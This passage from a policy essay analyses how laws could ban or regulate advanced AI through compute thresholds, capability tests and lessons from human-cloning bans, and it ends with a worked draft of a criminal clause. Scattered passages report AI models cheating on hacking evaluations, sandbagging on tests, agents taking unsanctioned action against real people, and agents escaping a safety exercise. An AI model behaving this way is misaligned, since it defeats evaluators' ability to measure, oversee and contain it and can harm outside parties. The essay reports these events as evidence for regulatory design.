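| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | 10²⁶ | The developer must take part in federal testing before deploying the system |
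| MIRI draft treaty | Proposed | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft treaty | Proposed | 10²³, for further training of models that predate the treaty | Ban |
| MIRI draft treaty | Proposed | 10²⁴ | Ban |

Only the treaty uses a computation threshold to ban anything outright. The other thresholds determine who has to publish, report or submit to tests, so a mistake does much less harm. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary work and can argue under the Act that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the draft treaty, however, unauthorised training that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the developer has no way to rebut this.

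Scher and colleagues admit that they would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and they set the limit low to allow for better training methods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and would have been illegal under this limit. Scher and colleagues compare their limit to the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison supports using numerical limits in treaties, but a kiloton measures the explosion itself, while an operation measures only one ingredient of an AI system.

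The treaty also limits hardware to make secret training harder. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed they would reach the 10²² threshold in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

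operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion (5 × 10¹¹) parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10¹³) tokens. The total is 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is six times the EU threshold and sixty times the treaty's limit, but below the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a further 4 × 10²⁵ operations of such training would bring the model to that law's threshold.

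The company then has the large model write 5 × 10¹² tokens of text and trains a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. The small model has 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters, so its training takes 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹², or 9 × 10²³ operations. That total is below every threshold except the treaty's lower ones. A coalition that enforced the treaty would have to approve and monitor the training, but would not have to forbid it. If the company started from a small model that existed before the treaty, the same training would exceed the limit of 10²³ operations and be illegal.

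The small model can gain much of the large one's skill on the tasks the text covers, but under the formula its computation is only one sixty-seventh of the large model's. The EU partly corrects for this by also counting the computation used to make synthetic data. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the large model used 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹², or 5 × 10²⁴, operations to write the text. Adding the small model's own training brings the total to 5.9 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold of 10²⁵. If the company had generated twice as much text and discarded the worse half, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold if the discarded text counts. The treaty appears to leave this computation out, because it defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, and writing text does not adjust them.

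### Better algorithms and longer thinking

*The role of compute thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an equally good model about every nine months. At that rate, a company could match the large model in the example with 10²⁵ operations after about two years, and with 10²⁴ after about four and a half. Neither threshold would then apply to a model as capable as one that both cover today. The estimates predate the recent use of AI in AI research, so the rate may now be faster.

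Computation also gets cheaper, so over time more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. A regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities, or raise it to cover only the largest companies. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act, but it will have to decide which aim matters more. Some researchers propose adjusting computation for algorithmic progress, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but they have no agreed index.

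The treaty responds by also restricting research into better training methods. This is consistent, because a fixed limit on computation can hold back AI only if the methods stay roughly the same. But it extends the rules from data centres to ideas, which inspectors will find much harder to observe than chips. The treaty's technical body could also lower the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

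Another weakness of training thresholds is that a finished model can do more if it is allowed to work for longer. It can reason at length, check its work, retry after a mistake, or make many separate attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured this effect by varying how many tokens models could use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80 per cent reliability. For the best models on AISI's short hacking tasks, this length rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

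Using 100 million tokens on the large model in the example would take roughly 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/500,000 of the operations used to train it. No training threshold would capture this added computation. The distilled model also costs about one-seventeenth as much to run per token, so a user with a fixed budget could run it for far longer. Legislators could try to limit the computation used to answer requests, but a popular chatbot that serves millions of harmless requests uses far more in total than a single hacker does.

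### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead apply when a model passes a test of some dangerous ability. Developers run many such tests, and governments and private companies run others, usually with the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's own safety rules already include a threshold of this kind. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

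AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had planted a weakness for models to find in earlier simulations, but it planted none in this one and gave the network stronger defences. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

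#### What a pass shows

The two Astra models can clearly break into a fairly well-defended network without human help. It is less certain how well they would do against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

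Whether the safeguards matter depends on what the law restricts. A rule about public release could reasonably rely on tests of the product as customers receive it, but a ban on building a dangerous system should rely on tests without safeguards, because a thief or a dishonest employee could remove them. The missing security team is a more serious limitation for the British bill, which covers systems that could overcome the police and the armed forces, because those forces would fight back.

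AISI said the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models. Other test results are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found that the model solved 39 per cent of Irregular's hard challenges on real software and hardware but none in the top category, "Elite". The two findings are compatible because a model can meet OpenAI's definition in either of two ways. Zero Energy is evidence of one, planning and carrying out a whole attack, while Irregular's challenges are closer to the other, finding unknown flaws in real systems. But if a criminal statute used a definition like this one, the prosecution would cite AISI's results and the defence Irregular's, and the jury would have to decide which test mattered.

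Models can also pass tests by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer file on the test computer has not shown that it can do the task, though it may have shown another ability that should worry the testers.

#### What a failure shows

A model may fail a test it is capable of passing, either through bad luck or because the evaluators stopped it too early. A model that succeeds one time in four has about a 6 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. AISI's earlier simulation, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

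Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that simulation, and AISI reported in April 2026 that it had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Legislators writing a law that applies to any system "capable of" such an attack would have to decide whether that success rate is enough, and it probably is for a hacker who can keep trying.

A model's test results depend on its tools as much as on the budget. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. Then a cheap harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, closed the gap between the models. If a legal threshold had separated Mythos from the rest, the weaker models would have crossed it without any change to their weights. A developer who had tested honestly could have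 ended up with a banned system because someone else had written a better harness.

A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test, or a model might underperform deliberately. Evaluators call this sandbagging, and AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it. A regulator can keep its tests secret to make cheating harder, but then developers cannot check in advance whether they comply.

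A statute that relied on test scores would therefore also have to specify at least the budget, the tools, the number of attempts, the success rate that counts and whether safeguards are on. Parliament or Congress could write these details into an Act, but they would soon be out of date, as the supercomputer limit was. Leaving them to a regulator would in effect let the regulator decide what the crime was.

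#### Testing comes after training

Even a good test can be run only after somebody has built the system. AISI spent four days in mid-November 2026 testing GPT-6.2 Astra, as Constantin reports, and OpenAI launched the model shortly afterwards. Those tests could inform a decision about release, but they came too late for a law meant to stop anyone from building such a system. Testing can also be dangerous. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

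Evaluators can reduce the delay by testing a model at intervals during training. A developer would then discover a new ability soon after it appeared, and could stop training before the ability grew much stronger. But frequent testing is expensive, and an unfinished model may fail tests that it would pass with a little more training and a good harness. So a regulator would need to stop training at a score below the one it considers dangerous.

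### Using computation to choose which models to test

Computation is known early, but tests reveal more about danger, so an obvious solution is to use both. The EU requires developers to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require federal testing above 10²⁶. *The role of compute thresholds* favours this approach, treating computation as a first filter rather than a measure of risk.

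The combination makes errors in the proxy less harmful. If crossing a threshold only triggers a test, regulators can set the threshold low and accept that most of the models they examine will be harmless. Setting the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ too low does more damage, because the limit forbids the harmless models as well. The treaty's technical body can authorise exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving cars, but developers of other systems would lose the benefit of a larger model without a chance to show that it was safe.

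A threshold used as a filter still misses models below it. The distilled model in the example would not automatically have to be tested under either the EU's law or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, although it might have the same dangerous skills as a model that would. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This is a sensible backstop, but it works only if the Commission knows about the model. A better rule would require developers to report any model they distil from one above the threshold and test it for the same abilities. This would work well inside a company, which knows where its training data came from, but badly for outsiders, who may unknowingly train on text that a large model wrote and someone else posted online.

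Small specialised models need a different filter. Researchers had MegaSyn, a modest drug-discovery program, look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, tried to deal with such cases by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Regulators would have to check the content of the training data as well as the amount of computation, and some dangerous models may need so little computation that no practical threshold would include them.

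The treaty applies a combined rule to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each run in advance, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. This gives developers a clear duty before they start and lets regulators act on what they learn. It also lets each of two rival governments veto the other's research, which would be hard for a country to accept if it expected its rival to use the veto for commercial advantage.

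The combination also helps when test results are inconclusive. In 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and it strengthened its safeguards. A regulator could adopt the same standard and refuse a permit until the developer resolved the doubt. A criminal court could not convict on that basis, because the prosecution has to prove what the system can do. Making it an offence to train above a stated amount of computation without a permit would avoid that difficulty.

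## Which drafting lessons carry over to AI

Legal writers already cite the cloning bans as a precedent for banning superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, names human cloning alongside biological and chemical weapons as a positive example of a red line. Hardly anyone has written about whether the wording of the cloning bans also holds lessons for AI, so most of the answers have to be inferred from how the biomedical laws fared.

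### Where the two fields differ

Britain's 2001 Act needed no scale or test because implanting an embryo is a single deliberate act. An AI model gains its abilities by degrees, and they may become apparent only after training. Drafters of an AI ban therefore have to choose a level of ability and decide when someone is to blame for a model reaching it.

Cloning bans also came before anyone could clone a person, so they outlawed nothing that people were already doing. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen complains that the bill would outlaw systems companies already have, a complaint with no counterpart in the cloning debates. A 2011 Nevada law, the first American statute on driverless cars, shows how a definition can mistakenly cover existing products. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the law defined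 artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance fell within its definition of an autonomous vehicle, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. But existing products also help drafters, because a legislature can now check its wording against dozens of AI models before it votes. In 1990 nobody had a cloned human embryo on which to test a definition.

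There was little demand for human cloning, and none from militaries, whereas companies and governments expect large commercial and military gains from advanced AI. A country that bans it may fear that a rival will get those gains instead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium serves a state's interest. That is plausible for a government convinced that an uncontrolled system would harm it as badly as its enemies, whoever built it. Governments did not need to inspect each other's fertility clinics to feel safe, but even a government convinced of the danger from AI would want to check that its rivals had stopped. The paper counts the lack of ways to verify AI agreements among the practical obstacles.

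A trained model is also easy to copy. Making a second cloned child would take another egg and another pregnancy, with the same poor odds of success, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can run as many copies as their computers allow. A cloning ban could survive one violation, but Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, compare a superintelligence built by a country outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. In their view, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed.

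### The argument over the cloning taboo

*Ask LW*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked why nobody had cloned a person when doing so seemed legal in many parts of the United States and would bring money and publicity to whoever did it first. Some supporters of an AI pause think the reason is a taboo. In one online exchange, a supporter asked how many human clones had ever been born, noting that the world is not a police state. The supporter predicted a similar taboo on AI once people accepted that it would probably kill them.

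A critic replied that several well-funded companies are trying to build human-level AI, but that was probably never the case for human cloning. The critic guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training a human-level system might eventually cost about one million, after which its owner could copy it. The payoff from AI would also be larger and come sooner. AI uses the same chips as video games, and few people are disgusted by chatbots. The critic also thought the world was unlikely to agree about the danger, because a dangerous system might behave well to deceive people.

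The supporter answered that a ban need only cover huge concentrations of chips at first, and that disgust might follow once robots took people's jobs. The supporter added that eugenics had also been respectable until the Nazis, but conceded that getting the world to agree before a disaster was a massive problem.

The critic has the stronger case. Technical failure probably did more than any taboo to prevent human clones, whereas AI already works. Doctors can also enforce their norms through professional licences, which AI engineers don't have. The supporter's point about chips is sound for now, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, training that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, and 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish it in under twenty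 minutes. An AI ban would therefore depend more on its wording and enforcement than the cloning bans have.

### Defining the result

In 1990 Britain banned a named cloning technique and Germany banned a result, and only the German wording covered the method that produced Dolly. An AI law could follow the German approach and name an ability without specifying how a system achieves it. Scher and colleagues warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop some other kind of AI. Congress made a similar mistake in 1992, when its royalty rules for digital tape recorders excluded recordings stored on computer drives. A court later held that the rules did not apply to an early MP3 player, and the law was obsolete within six years, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*.

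Such a definition works only if a court can recognise the result. A laboratory can at least compare two genomes, but *From Slaves to Synths?* expresses doubt that the law can easily define "likeness to a human mind" in computational terms. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, Katalina Hernandez proposes banning measurable precursors instead. Nuclear agreements use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile range of 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. For AI, she suggests, purely as illustrations, abilities such as replicating without help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically.

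An AI system's abilities are harder to measure than nuclear material. Two inspectors who weigh the same plutonium will get the same answer, but the result of a replication test depends on the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. So only part of the German lesson carries over. Legislators should name abilities rather than types of software, but they will need a regulator to keep deciding how to measure those abilities. They will also have to accept that the law will cover some software it doesn't need to. Scher and colleagues admit that their own definition of AI may be too broad and might need refining to exclude spellcheckers.

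### Proving that a model is a near copy

Australia let prosecutors prove cloning without showing that two genomes matched exactly, and Canada's definition depended only on where the chromosomes came from. Developers can also make near copies of an AI model by adjusting its weights, compressing them, or training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. Canada's approach would work well for altered weights, because small changes do not alter their origin, which the developer's logs should show. A distilled model shares no weights with the original, so the law would have to treat the original's answers as the source.

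Legislators might then presume that any model derived from a prohibited one is also prohibited, unless its maker shows otherwise. That would go further than Australia's cloning law, which spared prosecutors from proving that a clone was an exact genetic copy. Exactness was not why people objected to cloning. The AI presumption would spare prosecutors from proving that a model was dangerous, even though many distilled models are harmless. It is a reasonable basis for requiring a test or refusing a permit, but a poor one for a prison sentence.

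### Choosing the trigger act

Bans on transferring an embryo have caused fewer disputes about state of mind than the European rule, which depends on what a scientist "aims" to do. Transfer works well as a trigger because it is deliberate, leaves records, and comes months before the birth that the law is meant to prevent, but no step in AI development has all three advantages.

| Trigger act | Main evidence | Main weakness |
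|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Budgets, chip records, a report filed in advance | Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do |
| Continuing after a test reveals a prohibited ability | The test report and later computer logs | Developers may avoid testing |
| Internal use | Company records and staff testimony | Outsiders see nothing, and testing is hard to separate from use |
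| Release | Visible to everyone | Comes last, and nobody can recall published weights |

Scher and colleagues chose the start of training as the point where the ban applies, and their definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They argue that governments must act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control everyone who runs the system as well as everyone who trains such systems.

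A sharply defined act is easy to prove, but people can evade a ban on it by stopping just short. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing one orbit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* says this did not violate the treaty. A developer could similarly stay under a training limit by splitting one large run into several small ones, so the limit should count all the training that contributes to the same model.

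A developer who keeps training a model after a test reveals a prohibited ability knows what the model can do, and the prosecutor can prove it with the dated test report. The developer is then much like a doctor who learns that an embryo is a clone and transfers it anyway. But a rule that punishes only developers who know about the ability discourages testing, so the law would have to require tests at set points during training and punish anyone who skipped them.

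Internal use carries its own risks. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that models used inside a company often have fewer safeguards than the public versions and may have permission to change the company's code or start training runs. The EU's AI Act applies to "putting into service" as well as "placing on the market". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) interprets "putting into service" as covering internal use, since the Act defines it to include supply for one's own use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides and adds that, either way, developers who are going to release the riskiest models have duties during development.

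American rules are less complete. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 covers internal use but does not define how extensive it must be, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could be enforced only against systems released outside the company. They also explain that internal use is hard to define because a company can keep changing an internal model without any clear checkpoint, whereas a public product has versions and launch dates. An engineer who asks a half-trained model to find a bug may be testing it or using it. Inspectors inside the company, like those at American nuclear plants, could see what the engineer was doing, but they would still have to decide whether it counted as testing or use.

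Release is easy to identify and suits rules that protect customers. It comes too late for a ban meant to prevent loss of control, because a system could escape from its developer before release.

A legislature could create two offences, each with its own trigger. Starting a large training run without a permit would be the lesser offence, which inspectors could prove from chip records. Continuing after a positive test would be the serious crime, because the developer would then know about the danger.

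### Keeping the agreed core separate

Congress failed to ban cloned babies, probably because each side tied that ban to its position on embryo research. Sanders and Casar's bill also combines several measures, and Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would separate out the one on self-improvement.

This helps only if there is a core on which most people agree. *From Slaves to Synths?* reports that some 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. That is substantial backing, but some leading companies openly want to build superintelligence, whereas hardly anyone wanted cloned babies.

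Opponents of research cloning thought that reproductive cloning could not be separated from research in practice. First Things' *The Time Has Come to Outlaw Human Cloning* called a ban on human nuclear transfer the "only effective preventative". The record has not supported this so far, since Britain licensed research cloning and nobody is known to have been born as a result. The argument is stronger for AI, because a cloned embryo cannot leave its dish, while OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise in July 2026. Drafters therefore cannot simply copy Britain's distinction between research and reproduction. They could leave research on weaker systems legal, but a ban on building a system with a prohibited ability would have to apply in the laboratory too.

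### Using a permitted list

Britain's permitted list of 2008 bans even techniques that nobody has invented yet, but it relies on ordinary fertility practice changing slowly. AI software changes faster, so a list of approved ways to build it would outlaw many of next year's harmless products.

A list might work if it applied only to the largest models. Scher and colleagues propose that training runs above 10²² operations use only approved techniques. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of 7.2. Under their system, the next such invention would be illegal in large runs until inspectors had assessed it. Inspectors who found an unlisted method in use would also have evidence of forbidden research.

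The same rule would delay new methods that made models safer. It would also miss methods such as prompting, because the treaty's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters. The harness that closed the gap between strong and weak models in Booz Allen's hacking test would probably need no approval.

### Making exceptions

China's criminal article has no exceptions, but Britain made one for mitochondrial disease and left the rest of its ban intact. An AI ban would also need exceptions, for safety research and perhaps for medical systems. The American bill's federal approval procedure, as Cappelletti described it, is for systems short of superintelligence.

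The British procedure would be too slow for AI. The first regulations came seven years after the 2008 Act, whereas an AI regulator would have to decide on exceptions within weeks, subject to limits the legislature had already set on purpose, computing power and duration. British officials could explain mitochondrial replacement in public without helping anyone misuse it, but a full account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. The AI regulator could therefore publish who had received an exception, for what purpose and until when, and keep the technical details secret.

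A military exception could do the most damage to the ban. No defence ministry asked for permission to clone people, but one might well demand an exemption for AI. Rival governments would then assume that it was building what everyone else had to give up. Legislators should state in the text whether the ban binds the government itself, because otherwise officials may decide the question later in secret.

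### Creating a separate offence

A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, a charge that would not have worked against a qualified doctor. Existing law has a similar gap for AI. A developer whose system breaks into a bank might be guilty of a computer crime, but one who has built such a system and not yet used it may have broken no law.

Hernandez expects that an AI ban would by default become a form of product safety law, because the EU's AI Act has set that precedent. The Act bans companies from selling or using certain systems but not from developing them, and it relies mainly on fines, which large companies can treat as a cost of doing business. She compares this with tax avoidance, in which companies stay within the letter of the law and still get perhaps 80 per cent of what it was meant to prevent.

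Her case for tougher penalties is convincing, but she also wants strict liability, and her examples do not support it for a crime that carries a long prison sentence. She cites fines for poor data security, compensation for defective products, and American export law, under which supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. Nobody goes to prison for an innocent product defect, and American export law reserves prison for wilful violations. Strict liability would be unfair for the main offence because a developer cannot tell from a model's code what it is able to do, but it would suit a duty to obtain a permit or file a report, which a developer can meet by reading and following the rules.

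### Reaching conduct abroad

John Zhang's team avoided American rules by finishing its work in Mexico. France tries to prevent this by punishing its citizens for cloning anywhere in the world. A similar rule might be more useful for AI, because Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Export checks would be less useful for AI, because an embryo has to cross the border in a container, but a team in London can train a model on computers abroad without sending anything through customs. The offence should therefore cover anyone who directs the training from inside the country, wherever the computers are.

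Criminal law cannot stop a foreign government that wants the technology. This mattered little for cloning, since a clone born abroad threatened nobody. For AI, the Institute for Law and AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States let China buy chips on equal terms if China bans recursive self-improvement. The proposal accepts that China might then catch up or take the lead, and that many Americans would resist it for that reason. Selling the chips would also weaken America's ability to enforce the deal, because the United States could stop future sales but not take back chips China already had.

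### A draft clause and four tests

Suppose a legislature wants to ban AI that can do AI research by itself. It tells a regulator to write a test and keep it up to date, and it defines "the prohibited ability" as completing the research projects in that test without human direction. The first draft of the offence might read:

> No person may train, run or supply an AI model after learning that it has the prohibited ability.

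This rule specifies an ability but no method, and it applies when a company continues after a positive test. It does not mention possession, so a company that stops using a model does not have to destroy it. The drawback is that someone could steal the stored copy.

The first test is a distilled copy. A company learns that its large model has the prohibited ability and stops using that model, but has already trained a smaller one on its answers. The company can legally sell the smaller model because nobody has tested it, so the company has not learned that it has the ability. The legislature could add the words "or that it derives from a model with that ability and the regulator has not cleared it". A model would derive from another if its developer started from the other's weights or trained it mainly on the other's output. The revision closes the gap, but a harmless translation program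 trained mainly on the large model's text would also have to wait for clearance.

Next, an engineer takes a cheap model that lacks the ability and adds software that lets it run experiments, keep notes and retry after mistakes. The combination passes the regulator's test for the ability, but the draft does not cover it because the model alone still lacks the ability. The draft could borrow the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" from Sanders and Casar's summary, but that could make the model's developer responsible for tools that strangers invent later. It would be better to replace "model" with "system", meaning a model together with its tools and instructions, so that the engineer who combines them is responsible. But a law aimed at a few laboratories would then apply to everyone who builds software around a model, and the cheap model would stay on sale, so other engineers could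 upgrade it too.

Suppose the regulator improves its test and finds that a system already used in thousands of offices has the ability. Under the draft, an accountant who reads the news and leaves the program running commits a crime. The legislature could keep the strict rule for developers and give everyone else thirty days to stop using the system after the regulator publishes a notice. Customers would get fair warning, and a prosecutor could easily prove the date of the notice. But during those thirty days, thousands of people could lawfully keep running a system that the legislature considers too dangerous to exist, and some might copy it. A shorter period would reduce that risk but give hospitals and banks less time to replace software they depend on.

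The last case is a safety researcher who trains a system to have the prohibited ability and hide it, so that she can find out whether tests would detect it. She knows exactly what she has made, which makes her an easy person to convict. A general exemption for research would protect her, but a company could also claim it for product development, and Kwon and Casper found that research exemptions in existing AI rules already have unclear boundaries. A licence for a particular project is safer. With that exception, the clause reads:

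> No developer may train, run or supply an AI system after learning that it has the prohibited ability, or that it derives from a system with that ability and the regulator has not cleared it. No one else may run or supply such a system more than thirty days after the regulator publishes a notice naming it. These prohibitions do not apply to activity under a licence that states the purpose, the place and an end date.

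If the licence requires expensive security, university researchers may be unable to afford it, and the work may move to the companies whose systems they were trying to check. Licensed laboratories would also hold systems that are illegal everywhere else, and one of those systems could escape.

The offence has grown from 18 words to 72, and it still applies only after somebody has built a system and learned what it can do, so a developer who never tests the system does not commit it. To cover that developer, the legislature would need the separate offence of starting a large training run without a permit, and to make regular testing a condition of the permit. Every developer of a large model would then need permission to begin training, including those whose models turned out to be harmless.
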